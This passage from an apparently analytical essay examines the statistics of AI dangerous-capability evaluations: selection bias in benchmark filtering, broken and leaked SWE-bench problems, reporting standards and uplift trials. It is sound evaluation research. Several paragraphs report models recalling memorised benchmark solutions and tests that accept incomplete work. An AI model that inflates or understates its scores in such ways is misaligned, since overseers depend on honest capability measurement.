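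A recent benchmark suggests that difficulty varies in the way that makes such filters matter. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to measure how reliably AI models do things that people find easy, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that made at least one of seven models fail. Where a set had no flawed variant to discard, they dropped one that models usually got right.

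When Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on the final 544 questions, different models often failed the same ones. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. In sets where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the set. An earlier model's failures therefore help to predict a later model's, which is the condition for the filter to lower later scores.

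The filter can have a large effect even when errors are rare. Suppose 90% of candidate questions have a 1% error rate on every attempt and the other 10% have a 20% error rate, so that models err 2.9% of the time overall. Five models with four attempts each would produce at least one error on 18% of the first group and 99% of the second. The error rate on the questions that passed the filter would be 8.1%. Nobody could infer from that figure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues similarly treat only the order of the categories as meaningful in their comparison with people, not the absolute accuracy.

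The choice of models for the panel could also affect the ranking. Of the seven models in the larger panel, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A weakness found only in Google's models therefore had 12 chances to bring a variant into the test, while one found only in OpenAI's had four. OpenAI's models took three of the first four places, but they may be better at these tasks, and the overlap between different companies' failures makes the imbalance less important. None of the 18 models in the main ranking were on the panel, so no model was scored on its own past failures.

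The developer can fix this by running reference models on the final set of problems. In the constructed example, a strong reference model would solve about 45% of them, which would show the developer that 60% was the wrong rate to compare. Last year's model also has to attempt the problems again. Its recorded score on them is zero because the developer chose problems it had failed, but it would solve about 25% on a second attempt.

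### Problems removed after the test

A developer can do more harm by removing problems based on the tested model's results. Suppose it worries that solutions have leaked into the training data, so it reviews the problems the model solved and drops the suspicious ones. Suppose the model's solutions were all genuine, but the review wrongly flags 40% of them. A model with a 60% success rate would then have 36 solved problems left for every 40 failed ones, for an expected score of 47%. A model with a 40% success rate would have 24 left for every 60 failed ones, for an expected score of 29%.

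Bayarri and Berger's rule applies directly here. The probability that a problem stays in the score is 0.76 for the stronger model and 0.84 for the weaker one. The correction multiplies the uncorrected ratio of 3.4 in favour of 40% by (0.76/0.84)^45, or about 0.011. The corrected ratio favours 60% by 27 to 1.

| Share of genuine solutions dropped | Likely number dropped | Ratio for 21 of 45 |
|---|---|---|
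| 0 | 0 | 3.4 to 1 for 40% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.3 to 1 for 40% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.2 to 1 for 60% |
| 30% | 9 | 7.1 to 1 for 60% |
| 40% | 14 | 27 to 1 for 60% |

If the developer wrongly dropped three solved problems, the full result was 24 of 48, which favours neither rate, so three mistakes are enough to cancel the original evidence. If it wrongly dropped 14, the full result was 35 of 59, which favours 60% by 86 to 1. This is stronger than the 27 to 1 in the table because the reader now knows the number of dropped problems and not only the rate. When a developer publishes the results for the removed problems, readers can repeat the calculation with and without them instead of guessing how it chose which to remove.

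A larger test doesn't solve the problem. If no problems are missing, a score of 210 of 450 favours 40% over 60% by about 190,000 to 1. If the developer had dropped 40% of the solved problems, the same score would favour 60% by about 190 trillion to 1. Bayarri and Berger found a similar limit in an example where the cut-off for recording an observation was known only to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. With five observations, the estimate of the average could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5. With 50, it could still be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22, and more data would never narrow that range below 0.4.

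The bias arises because some clean problems are wrongly flagged as leaked, and this can happen only to solved problems. It would disappear if the developer checked failed problems for leaks as carefully as solved ones. Dropping 40% of all problems, whether solved or failed, would shorten the test but leave the ratio at 3.4 for any given score. Dropping only solved problems is also harmless if the check is perfect and a leak always leads to a solution, because then every leaked problem is among the solved ones.

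### Broken problems and memorised solutions

The running example comes from a benchmark with both kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked.

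Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of Anthropic's 45 problems, which is below the 50% threshold, but a few impossible problems could change that result. If four of the 24 it failed were impossible, its score on the rest would be 21 of 41, which is above the threshold. If nine were impossible, its score would be 21 of 36, and the likelihood ratio would favour 60% over 40% by 11 to 1. OpenAI found a much higher share of faults than four in 24 among the problems it audited, but nobody has published how many of these 24 are faulty.

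If some of Opus 4.5's 21 successes came from memorised solutions, the score overstates its ability to solve new problems. OpenAI found that Opus 4.5 could recall the fix for one problem from the Astropy project, including a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI also noticed that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in later release notes. The 21 of 45 could therefore be too low or too high, and the likelihood ratio doesn't show which.

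An audit that starts from failures can find problems with impossible tests, which are nearly always among the failures, but it tends to miss problems whose tests accept incomplete solutions, because those are usually among the successes. If the audit wrongly judges a problem faulty, it removes a genuine failure and raises the score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this errs on the side of caution, whereas the same mistake in an audit of successes lowers the score and makes the model look safer.

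OpenAI's next audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public problems that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the problems, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged problem. They had to form a judgement from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, which is a good way to keep a model's results from influencing the verdict. They judged 249 problems to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. For 9.4% of the 731 problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept incomplete solutions.

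OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models had scored 80.3% on the benchmark. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken problems.

### Missing problems in published results

Readers can sometimes see that problems are missing but not why. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes sets of hacking challenges and charts how many the model solved, but the descriptions and charts give different totals for the number of challenges.

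| Type of challenge | Number in the description | Number in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 |
| Exploiting software on a server | 9 | 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 |
| Networks | 4 | 6 |

Anthropic does not explain these differences in the card. It says it left out one of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark included in these categories, because of technical and time constraints, but that could account for only one of the ten missing challenges. An out-of-date description or a change in how Anthropic sorted the challenges might account for all the differences, including the extra network challenges. It would be wrong to infer that Anthropic removed challenges because of the results. Its policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability at the time, so no required safeguard depended on these totals.

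Even without an explanation for the missing challenges, readers can calculate how much they could change the score. If a model solved nine of 13 web challenges, it would have solved between nine and 11 of the full 15, or 60% to 73%. The four missing cryptography challenges leave a range of 18 percentage points. These ranges hold whatever the reason for the omission, but they are often too wide to show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

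A short explanation of why test items are missing can make the gap much less worrying. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems because those are the ones it has validated on its own computers. The other 16 could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. They may be harder than average if complicated software is also difficult to install, but the reason for excluding them doesn't depend on which problems a particular model solved.

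### P-values under the same selection

Significance tests don't avoid this problem, because a p-value also depends on the score expected from a model with a given ability. The table below covers the two constructed examples, and its last column gives the probability that the stronger model would solve 21 or fewer of 45 problems.

| Choice of problems | Expected score, stronger model | Expected score, weaker model | Ratio for 21 of 45 | p-value against the stronger model |
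|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the pool | 60% | 40% | 3.4 to 1 for weaker | 0.048 |
| Failures of last year's model | 45% | 25% | 134 to 1 for stronger | 0.65 |
| 40% of solved problems dropped | 47% | 29% | 27 to 1 for stronger | 0.52 |

A developer that ignored the selection would report p = 0.048 in all three cases and rule out the stronger model at the 5% level. If it cleared every model that scored 21 or lower, it would clear the stronger model about half the time or more, while believing that it did so only one time in 20. Confidence limits, severity and e-values would be wrong for the same reason.

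Error control helps here because it encourages developers to describe their full procedure. Anyone who asks how often that procedure would clear a dangerous model has to include the review for leaks. A follower of Royall who believes that only the observed data matter might overlook the review, although the law of likelihood requires correcting for it, just as it does for the best of several scores.

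### Selection by human completion time

Some selection is harmless if the developer describes it. Anthropic chose problems by estimated completion time, which almost certainly made the test harder than a random sample from the benchmark. But the estimates did not depend on what Opus 4.5 or any other model could solve, and readers can understand what type of problem they define. The ratio of 3.4 is therefore a valid comparison of success rates of 40% and 60% on problems of that type.

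The same defence can be made for problems that an earlier model failed, since 3.4 is also a valid comparison of 40% and 60% success rates on those problems. But nobody has a natural idea of how well a dangerous model should do on "problems that last year's model failed", so people will tend to use rates they know from elsewhere. The defence fails completely when a developer drops problems that the tested model solved, because the remaining problems then differ from model to model.

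Even harmless selection changes what the threshold means. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do most tasks that take two to eight hours, but some of the 45 problems may take only a little over an hour. Suppose the model solves 18 of 30 problems that take one to two hours and three of 15 that take longer. The total is again 21, but the success rate on the longer problems is 20%. This mismatch makes a rule-out evaluation more cautious, because a model that can't solve half of a set that includes shorter problems probably can't solve half of the longer ones either.

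### Human baselines on part of a test

A threshold based on human performance adds a second set of results, which the choice of test items can also bias. In a bioinformatics test, Anthropic had experts with doctorates attempt only some of the tasks, on which they scored 0.623. Opus 4.5 scored 0.737 on the whole test and 0.732 on the tasks the experts had attempted. Reporting both of the model's scores allowed a direct comparison with the experts and showed that the subset was not unusually easy or hard for the model.

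A subset of test items that is of average difficulty for a model may be much harder or easier than average for experts. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, and were good at counting objects, which models often got wrong.

Anthropic reports that biologists scored 14% on a subset of its "creative biology" questions and that Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on the whole test, but it doesn't give the model's score on the subset, which would allow a direct comparison. The gap is so wide that the model probably did better on the same questions too, but this isn't certain. If the biologists had answered half of the questions, for example, the model could have solved nearly all of the other half and only about 5% of theirs.

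*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how filtering can raise a human baseline. Four people attempted each of 315 original questions and answered correctly 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then removed the questions that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly. Accuracy on the remaining 251 was 90.8%, and it remained 90.8% after a later audit cut the set to 136 questions.

Part of that rise is an artefact of the filter, which removes the questions on which people were unlucky. Even if all the questions had been equally hard and the mistakes purely a matter of chance, filtering would have raised accuracy from 80% to about 88%. Fresh volunteers would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the final set. The paper reports both figures, but a developer that used the higher one as a threshold would set it too high.

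### Item response models

Examiners have a standard way to compare people who took different versions of a test. An item response model gives each question a difficulty and each person an ability on the same scale. In its simplest form, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the probability that someone with ability θ solves a question of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

If a test-taker's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The computerised mastery tests that Bartroff and colleagues studied use statistical models of this kind, which let students answer different questions. An AI developer could estimate the problems' difficulties from many earlier AI models' results, then estimate a new model's ability from whichever problems remained in the test.

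This would repair the comparison when the developer has kept only an earlier model's failures. The easy and hard problems in that example fit the Rasch model exactly, because the strong model's odds of success are 27/7, or about 3.9, times the weak model's on both kinds. If the developer knows that 11 of the 45 problems are easy and 34 are hard, a score of 21 out of 45 favours the strong model by about 2,250 to 1, regardless of which 21 the model solved. This ratio is higher than the 134 to 1 calculated earlier because the developer no longer has to allow for chance variation in how many easy problems the test contains.

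The repair works because it meets Rubin's condition. Which results are missing for the new model depends only on which problems the earlier model failed, and the analysis now includes those failures. But the developer has to use the earlier model's results on the whole pool. If it estimated difficulty only from the problems it kept, all of which the earlier model failed, every problem would look harder than it is.

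An item response model can't correct for dropping problems that the tested model itself solved. Even if the developer knew the exact difficulty of every problem, removing the model's successes would still make its score too low. The simple version also assumes that all models find the same problems hard. Kelly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because models differ greatly in how much worse they do when a question includes an image. For Claude Fable 5.1, the share of question sets that it answered reliably fell by 46 percentage points, while for GPT-6.2 Astra it fell by eight. An item response model that includes several kinds of ability can allow for such differences, but it needs more data, and difficulties estimated from last year's models may not apply to a new one that works differently.

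Leaked solutions cause trouble here too. A problem whose solution is in every other model's training data will look easy, so the item response model will treat success on it as normal for a weak model. That is roughly right if the new model has also seen the solution, but not if it hasn't.

### Random samples

The simplest protection is to draw the problems at random from a large pool before any testing. Success rates measured on the pool then apply to the sample, apart from chance variation, and the ratio of 3.4 is valid. If some problems later turn out to be faulty, reviewers who don't know the results can decide which ones to remove, and the developer can replace them with new random draws.

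Random sampling only justifies generalising from the sample to the pool. If the pool consists of problems that earlier models failed, a random sample from it has the same bias, and if 30% of the pool's problems are broken, about 30% of the sample will be too. Problems in a public pool will also leak into training data in time. OpenAI now favours tests with new, privately written problems, which reduces leaks but requires someone to decide what the problems should be like.

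### From the pool to real use

Developers can't draw a random sample of the tasks that might help someone cause severe harm, because no complete list of those tasks exists. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a 60% score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set. Real-world tasks don't come from that set, so the score may not predict performance on them. Kaur treats statistical strength as only one of three requirements. The test must also represent the conditions in which people will use the model, and good results must extend beyond its particular prompts.

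People who misuse a model also choose their own tasks, so the same score of 21 out of 45, or 47%, is compatible with very different chances of success. If the model had a 47% chance of completing each of three independent routes to a goal, at least one would work 85% of the time. If the goal instead required five independent steps, each with a 47% chance, the person would succeed only 2% of the time.

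Users may also find better ways to get results from a model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With new supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They conclude that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper one.

A low score can be evidence of low ability when the developer has run a positive control, so that conclusion is too strong if it rules this out. But a likelihood ratio can't show how much better the model would do with other tools, or on the problems that a determined attacker would choose. For that, the developer needs separate evidence about how well scores on its test predict success at the harmful task.

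## What a report must publish, and how the result could be worded

Readers can correct a likelihood ratio for repeated attempts or selected problems only if the developer publishes the figures needed. For the 45 software problems, Anthropic published the number of problems, the number solved, the threshold and the rule for choosing the problems. Readers can draw the simple likelihood function from these, but they can't work out what the ten trials add. Developers publish less than this for many dangerous-capability results.

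### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it fully.

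Several criteria require the developer to report figures needed for a likelihood function. The developer must state how many items the test contained and, if it used part of a longer test, how it chose them. It must give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs used to calculate the score. It must also state which scores would count as evidence for or against the capability, whether it decided this before the test, and what results would have changed its conclusion.

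STREAM doesn't ask for the results on each question, so a developer could copy one of its example answers faithfully and still make its result look much more precise than it is. That example gives an average score of 47.3% from ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and ten runs with that much scatter would produce an interval of about this width. The interval therefore seems to show only how much the score varies when the model repeats the same questions. The test in the examples has 48 questions, so the choice of questions could add an uncertainty of up to 14 points in either direction.

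### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues had helped to write STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

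Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. Counting criteria met at least in part, the best-described test in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test, but none published everything a reader would want for calculating a likelihood ratio. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores to compare their models with, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores.

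When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts had to select every correct answer while the model only had to choose one.

That difference in format can hide a real improvement. OpenAI used the easier format and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the test, later used the harder format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A likelihood ratio is meaningless if its success rates come from one format and the score from the other.

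None of the three companies stated what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher risk level. This omission matters most for likelihood ratios, because stating such results is the first step towards stating what scores to expect from a dangerous model. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish an indicative, non-binding set of results in advance.

### Counting prompts or responses

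Reports on harmful answers have similar gaps. Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and May 2025 and found exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials in only one case. None reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

Kaur also shows that exact figures can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that, on four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the result favours a harm rate of 1% over 5% by about 1,000 to 1. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If only those four prompts drew harmful responses, anywhere from four to 20 of the 1,640 were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. A reader who wants to know how often users will receive a harmful response therefore can't draw the right likelihood function.

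### Anthropic's cards in 2026

Anthropic's newer cards contain more detail in some places, but a reader often still can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on the first long virology task, against a benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic says it reports the highest score from several snapshots, but the text doesn't include the number of subtasks used to calculate the score or the other snapshots' scores.

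The same card gives an exact count for the DNA-design test, in which Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens. Anthropic warns that the protocol makes parts of the grading vary between models, and is not confident that differences on this test reflect differences in real ability. A binomial calculation would not account for this variation in grading.

For a test in which models design RNA sequences, Anthropic plots each of a model's eight attempts as a separate point. This is better than an average alone because readers can see the spread. But the chart of scores leaves out attempts below the median human score, so it understates the spread for models that sometimes did badly.

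Anthropic ran no human trials for Opus 5. It concluded that the model was weaker in biology than Claude Mythos 5 based partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other.

If success means delivering all 30, Mythos 5 succeeded in its only run and Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. The best-fitting success rates are 100% for Mythos 5 and zero for Opus 5, which make this outcome certain. If both models had the same success rate, the outcome would have a probability of at most 4/27, when that rate is one-third. The result therefore favours different success rates over equal ones by at most 6.75 to 1, even with the rates chosen to fit the result. Anthropic also looked at how the runs went wrong, which may well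 be more informative than the count.

### The virology uplift trial

In Anthropic's trial of virus protocols, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. The threshold was 2, so this result was even closer to the threshold than 21 out of 45. Anthropic reports an average score of 0.668 for the group with the model. Dividing this by 1.97 gives about 0.339 for the control group, so the group with the model needed just over 0.678 to reach the threshold. If the trial used the same 96-point marking scheme as Anthropic's later trials, the group fell about one point short.

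The time limit also affected the comparison. Both groups had four days, whereas the groups in the earlier trial with Claude Opus 4 had two. In that trial, participants with the model scored 0.498, or 1.82 times their control group's average, so the control group averaged about 0.274. The Opus 4.5 participants scored 2.4 times that average. Anthropic was right to compare each group with its own controls, but more time can lower the ratio by raising the controls' scores, and the ratio can't reach 2 if the controls average more than half the maximum score.

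A likelihood function for the uplift also depends on the size of each group and the spread of individual scores, and the original card's text gives neither. Anthropic published the group sizes five months later in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (10 people with the model and 11 without), but that card's text doesn't give the spread either.

The spread makes an enormous difference. If the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₀ members, averages *m*₁ and *m*₀, and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₀, the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

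√(*s*₁²/(*n*₁*m*₁²) + *s*₀²/(*n*₀*m*₀²))

The table applies this formula to three possible standard deviations, assuming for simplicity that both groups had the same one. The last column compares a true twofold uplift with a 1.5-fold one.

| Standard deviation of scores | 95% interval for the uplift | Likelihood ratio, 2 over 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 million |
| 0.10 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 38 |
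| 0.20 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 2.5 |

With groups this small, the formula overstates the precision, so the large ratios in particular are too high. All three ratios favour the twofold uplift, because 1.97 is much closer to 2 than to 1.5, but they range from weak evidence to near certainty. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the 21 individual scores, which would take up two lines and would not help anyone misuse a virus.

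The later card also changes the figures for the trial's other measure, critical failures. It gives an average of 5.6 instead of 5.8 for what appears to be the same group, without explaining the difference. It replaces the threshold of 4.5 with a stricter benchmark of 1.8, because the task concerns a known and published protocol. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but is far above the new benchmark.

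The stricter figure is defensible because Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, and because a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. But readers need to know whether a developer chose a new threshold before or after it saw the results. Anthropic also describes the protocols from the Mythos Preview group as "significantly better" than those from the six controls, but reports no test or p-value in the text.

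### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports enough for readers to do their own calculations. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and mid-2025 AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

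The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value for a benefit from AI was 0.759.

These counts are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, but the ratio again depends on which success rates are compared. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Compared with that assumption, the result favours a rate of 18.8% in both groups by about 300 million to 1. Both hypotheses greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed, so this ratio is less decisive than it looks.

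A fairer comparison lets the success rate without AI take whatever value fits best under each hypothesis. The result then favours no effect over a doubling by only 2.6 to 1, and over a tripling by 7.2 to 1. Fixing that rate at 6% under both hypotheses raises the ratio against a doubling to 7.7. All three ratios are weak evidence by Royall's standard.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is too strong as a statement about relative risk, since the interval includes a doubling. They also acknowledge that the low success rates left the trial with little power. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

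To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they disclose having chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as probable, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. A reader who distrusts this analysis can use the counts instead.

The paper is just as useful where two analyses give different results. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Reporting only one of these comparisons would have made the result look more reassuring or more alarming, depending on which was chosen.

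### The minimum to publish

For a test that counts solved problems, six pieces of information would let readers calculate and correct a likelihood ratio. The table compares them with what STREAM and Kaur's reporting template require.

| Information | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Yes | Yes |
| Number solved | A summary such as the average | Exact count |
| Attempts at each item, with the results | Number of runs only | Attempts and their correlation |
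| How the developer chose or removed items | Yes, for parts of longer tests and ambiguous questions | No |
| All runs and snapshots, including unpublished scores | Model versions, and the runs behind the score | No |
| Success rates compared, and why | A threshold and the reason for it | Rates for dangerous and acceptable models |

Of the two standards, STREAM covers more of how the developer ran the test, and Kaur covers more of what a likelihood ratio needs. Neither requires a list of all the runs, and without one, readers can't tell whether a score is ordinary or the best or worst of several.

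Kaur's 22-field template is for tests in which the model did nothing harmful, so its likelihood-ratio formula assumes zero harmful outcomes. For a score such as 21 of 45, a developer would have to use the binomial formula instead. Developers already have the counts the template needs, but they probably don't know how often the test would raise an alarm about an acceptable model. Kaur claims that they already hold all the data, but elsewhere calls this rate hard to estimate.

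A spreadsheet would meet most of the minimum requirements. It would have one row for each problem, including any the developer removed, and one column for each attempt. If the problems are dangerous to publish, the developer can identify them by number. STREAM also allows developers to show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them.

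### Four ways to word one result

With the figures in hand, the developer still has to put the result into words. Each of these statements about Claude Opus 4.5 is accurate if the 45 problems were independent trials:

- The model solved 21 of 45 problems, which is not significantly below a success rate of 50% (p = 0.38).
- The model's score is 3.4 times as probable at a success rate of 40% as at 60%.
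- The 95% upper confidence limit for the model's success rate is 59.9%.
- If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 67% chance that the model's rate is below 50%.

Many readers will misread the p-value in the first statement as a 38% chance that the model is at or above the threshold. That mistake does little harm here because the fourth statement happens to put the chance at 33%. It would be worse to take "not significantly below" to mean that the model has reached the threshold. The reverse test has a p-value of 0.72, which could lead readers to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model is below the threshold.

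People can easily misread the likelihood ratio as meaning that a success rate of 40% is now 3.4 times as probable as 60%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose one innocent person in a million would match a DNA sample. A country of 60 million people would then contain about 60 innocent matches, so a match alone doesn't mean that a suspect has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. Similarly, a reader who thought 60% was four times as probable as 40% before the test should still think 60% slightly more probable after it. The sentence reporting the ratio also mentions only two rates, so readers can't tell from it that 50% fits the score better than either.

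Readers often take a 95% confidence limit to mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below it. This mistake is again minor, because with a uniform prior the chance that the rate is below 59.9% is about 96%. The words "upper limit" can mislead readers more seriously, because they suggest a ceiling on what the model can do. The limit accounts only for chance variation on problems of this kind, under the same test conditions.

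Only the Bayesian statement gives the probability that the model is below the threshold, which is what most people want to know. Its weakness is that a journalist or a busy official may leave out the opening clause. Readers then can't tell that a different prior, such as the earlier one in which capable models always solve between 50% and 60% of the problems, would change the 67% to 31%. Some readers will also take "below 50%" to mean "safe", but that depends on whether the threshold is in the right place.

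No single sentence avoids all these mistakes, but a short paragraph can prevent the worst of them:

> Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems (46.7%), against a threshold of 50%. Assuming the problems were independent trials, the score favours a success rate of 40% over 60% by 3.4 to 1, but also 50% over 40% by 1.4 to 1. Both ratios are weak evidence. The test does not show which side of the threshold the model is on, and a success rate of nearly 60% is still plausible.

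The two ratios support different conclusions, so it is hard to quote this paragraph as a verdict either way. A developer that has tested a capable reference model should use that model's success rate in place of 60% and say so. It could also test the wording before publication by giving a few dozen officials different versions and asking how likely they think it is that the model being evaluated is above the threshold. If their answers depend heavily on which version they read, the wording needs more work.

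### Expert opinion and staff surveys

Some of the evidence behind recent release decisions, such as the staff survey that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, doesn't fit any of these wordings. None of the 18 staff said that the model could replace a junior researcher, so the usual formula for a count of zero gives an upper limit of 15% on the share of similar staff who would say yes. This isn't a limit on the chance that the model has the ability. A likelihood ratio would require an estimate of how often such staff would say yes about a model that could do the job, and nobody has yet been able to ask them about one. Half of the same staff reported that the model had at least doubled their productivity, which suggests that the answer depends a lot on the question.

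Other judgements don't involve a count. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change may be sensible, but neither term comes with a number, so outsiders can't tell how much the incidents changed the company's mind.

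Expert testing is easier to improve. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help with biological and chemical weapons from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic said that if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4, this would be a meaningful sign that the model might be able to help with new weapons. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

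To turn this into a likelihood ratio, a reader needs to know how often the specialists would give a 4 to someone who deserved it. Anthropic could measure this by having the specialists question a world-leading expert through the same chat window, without telling them whether they were talking to a person or a model. If only one specialist in ten gave the expert a 4, the absence of 4s for the model would be only weak evidence that the model didn't deserve one.
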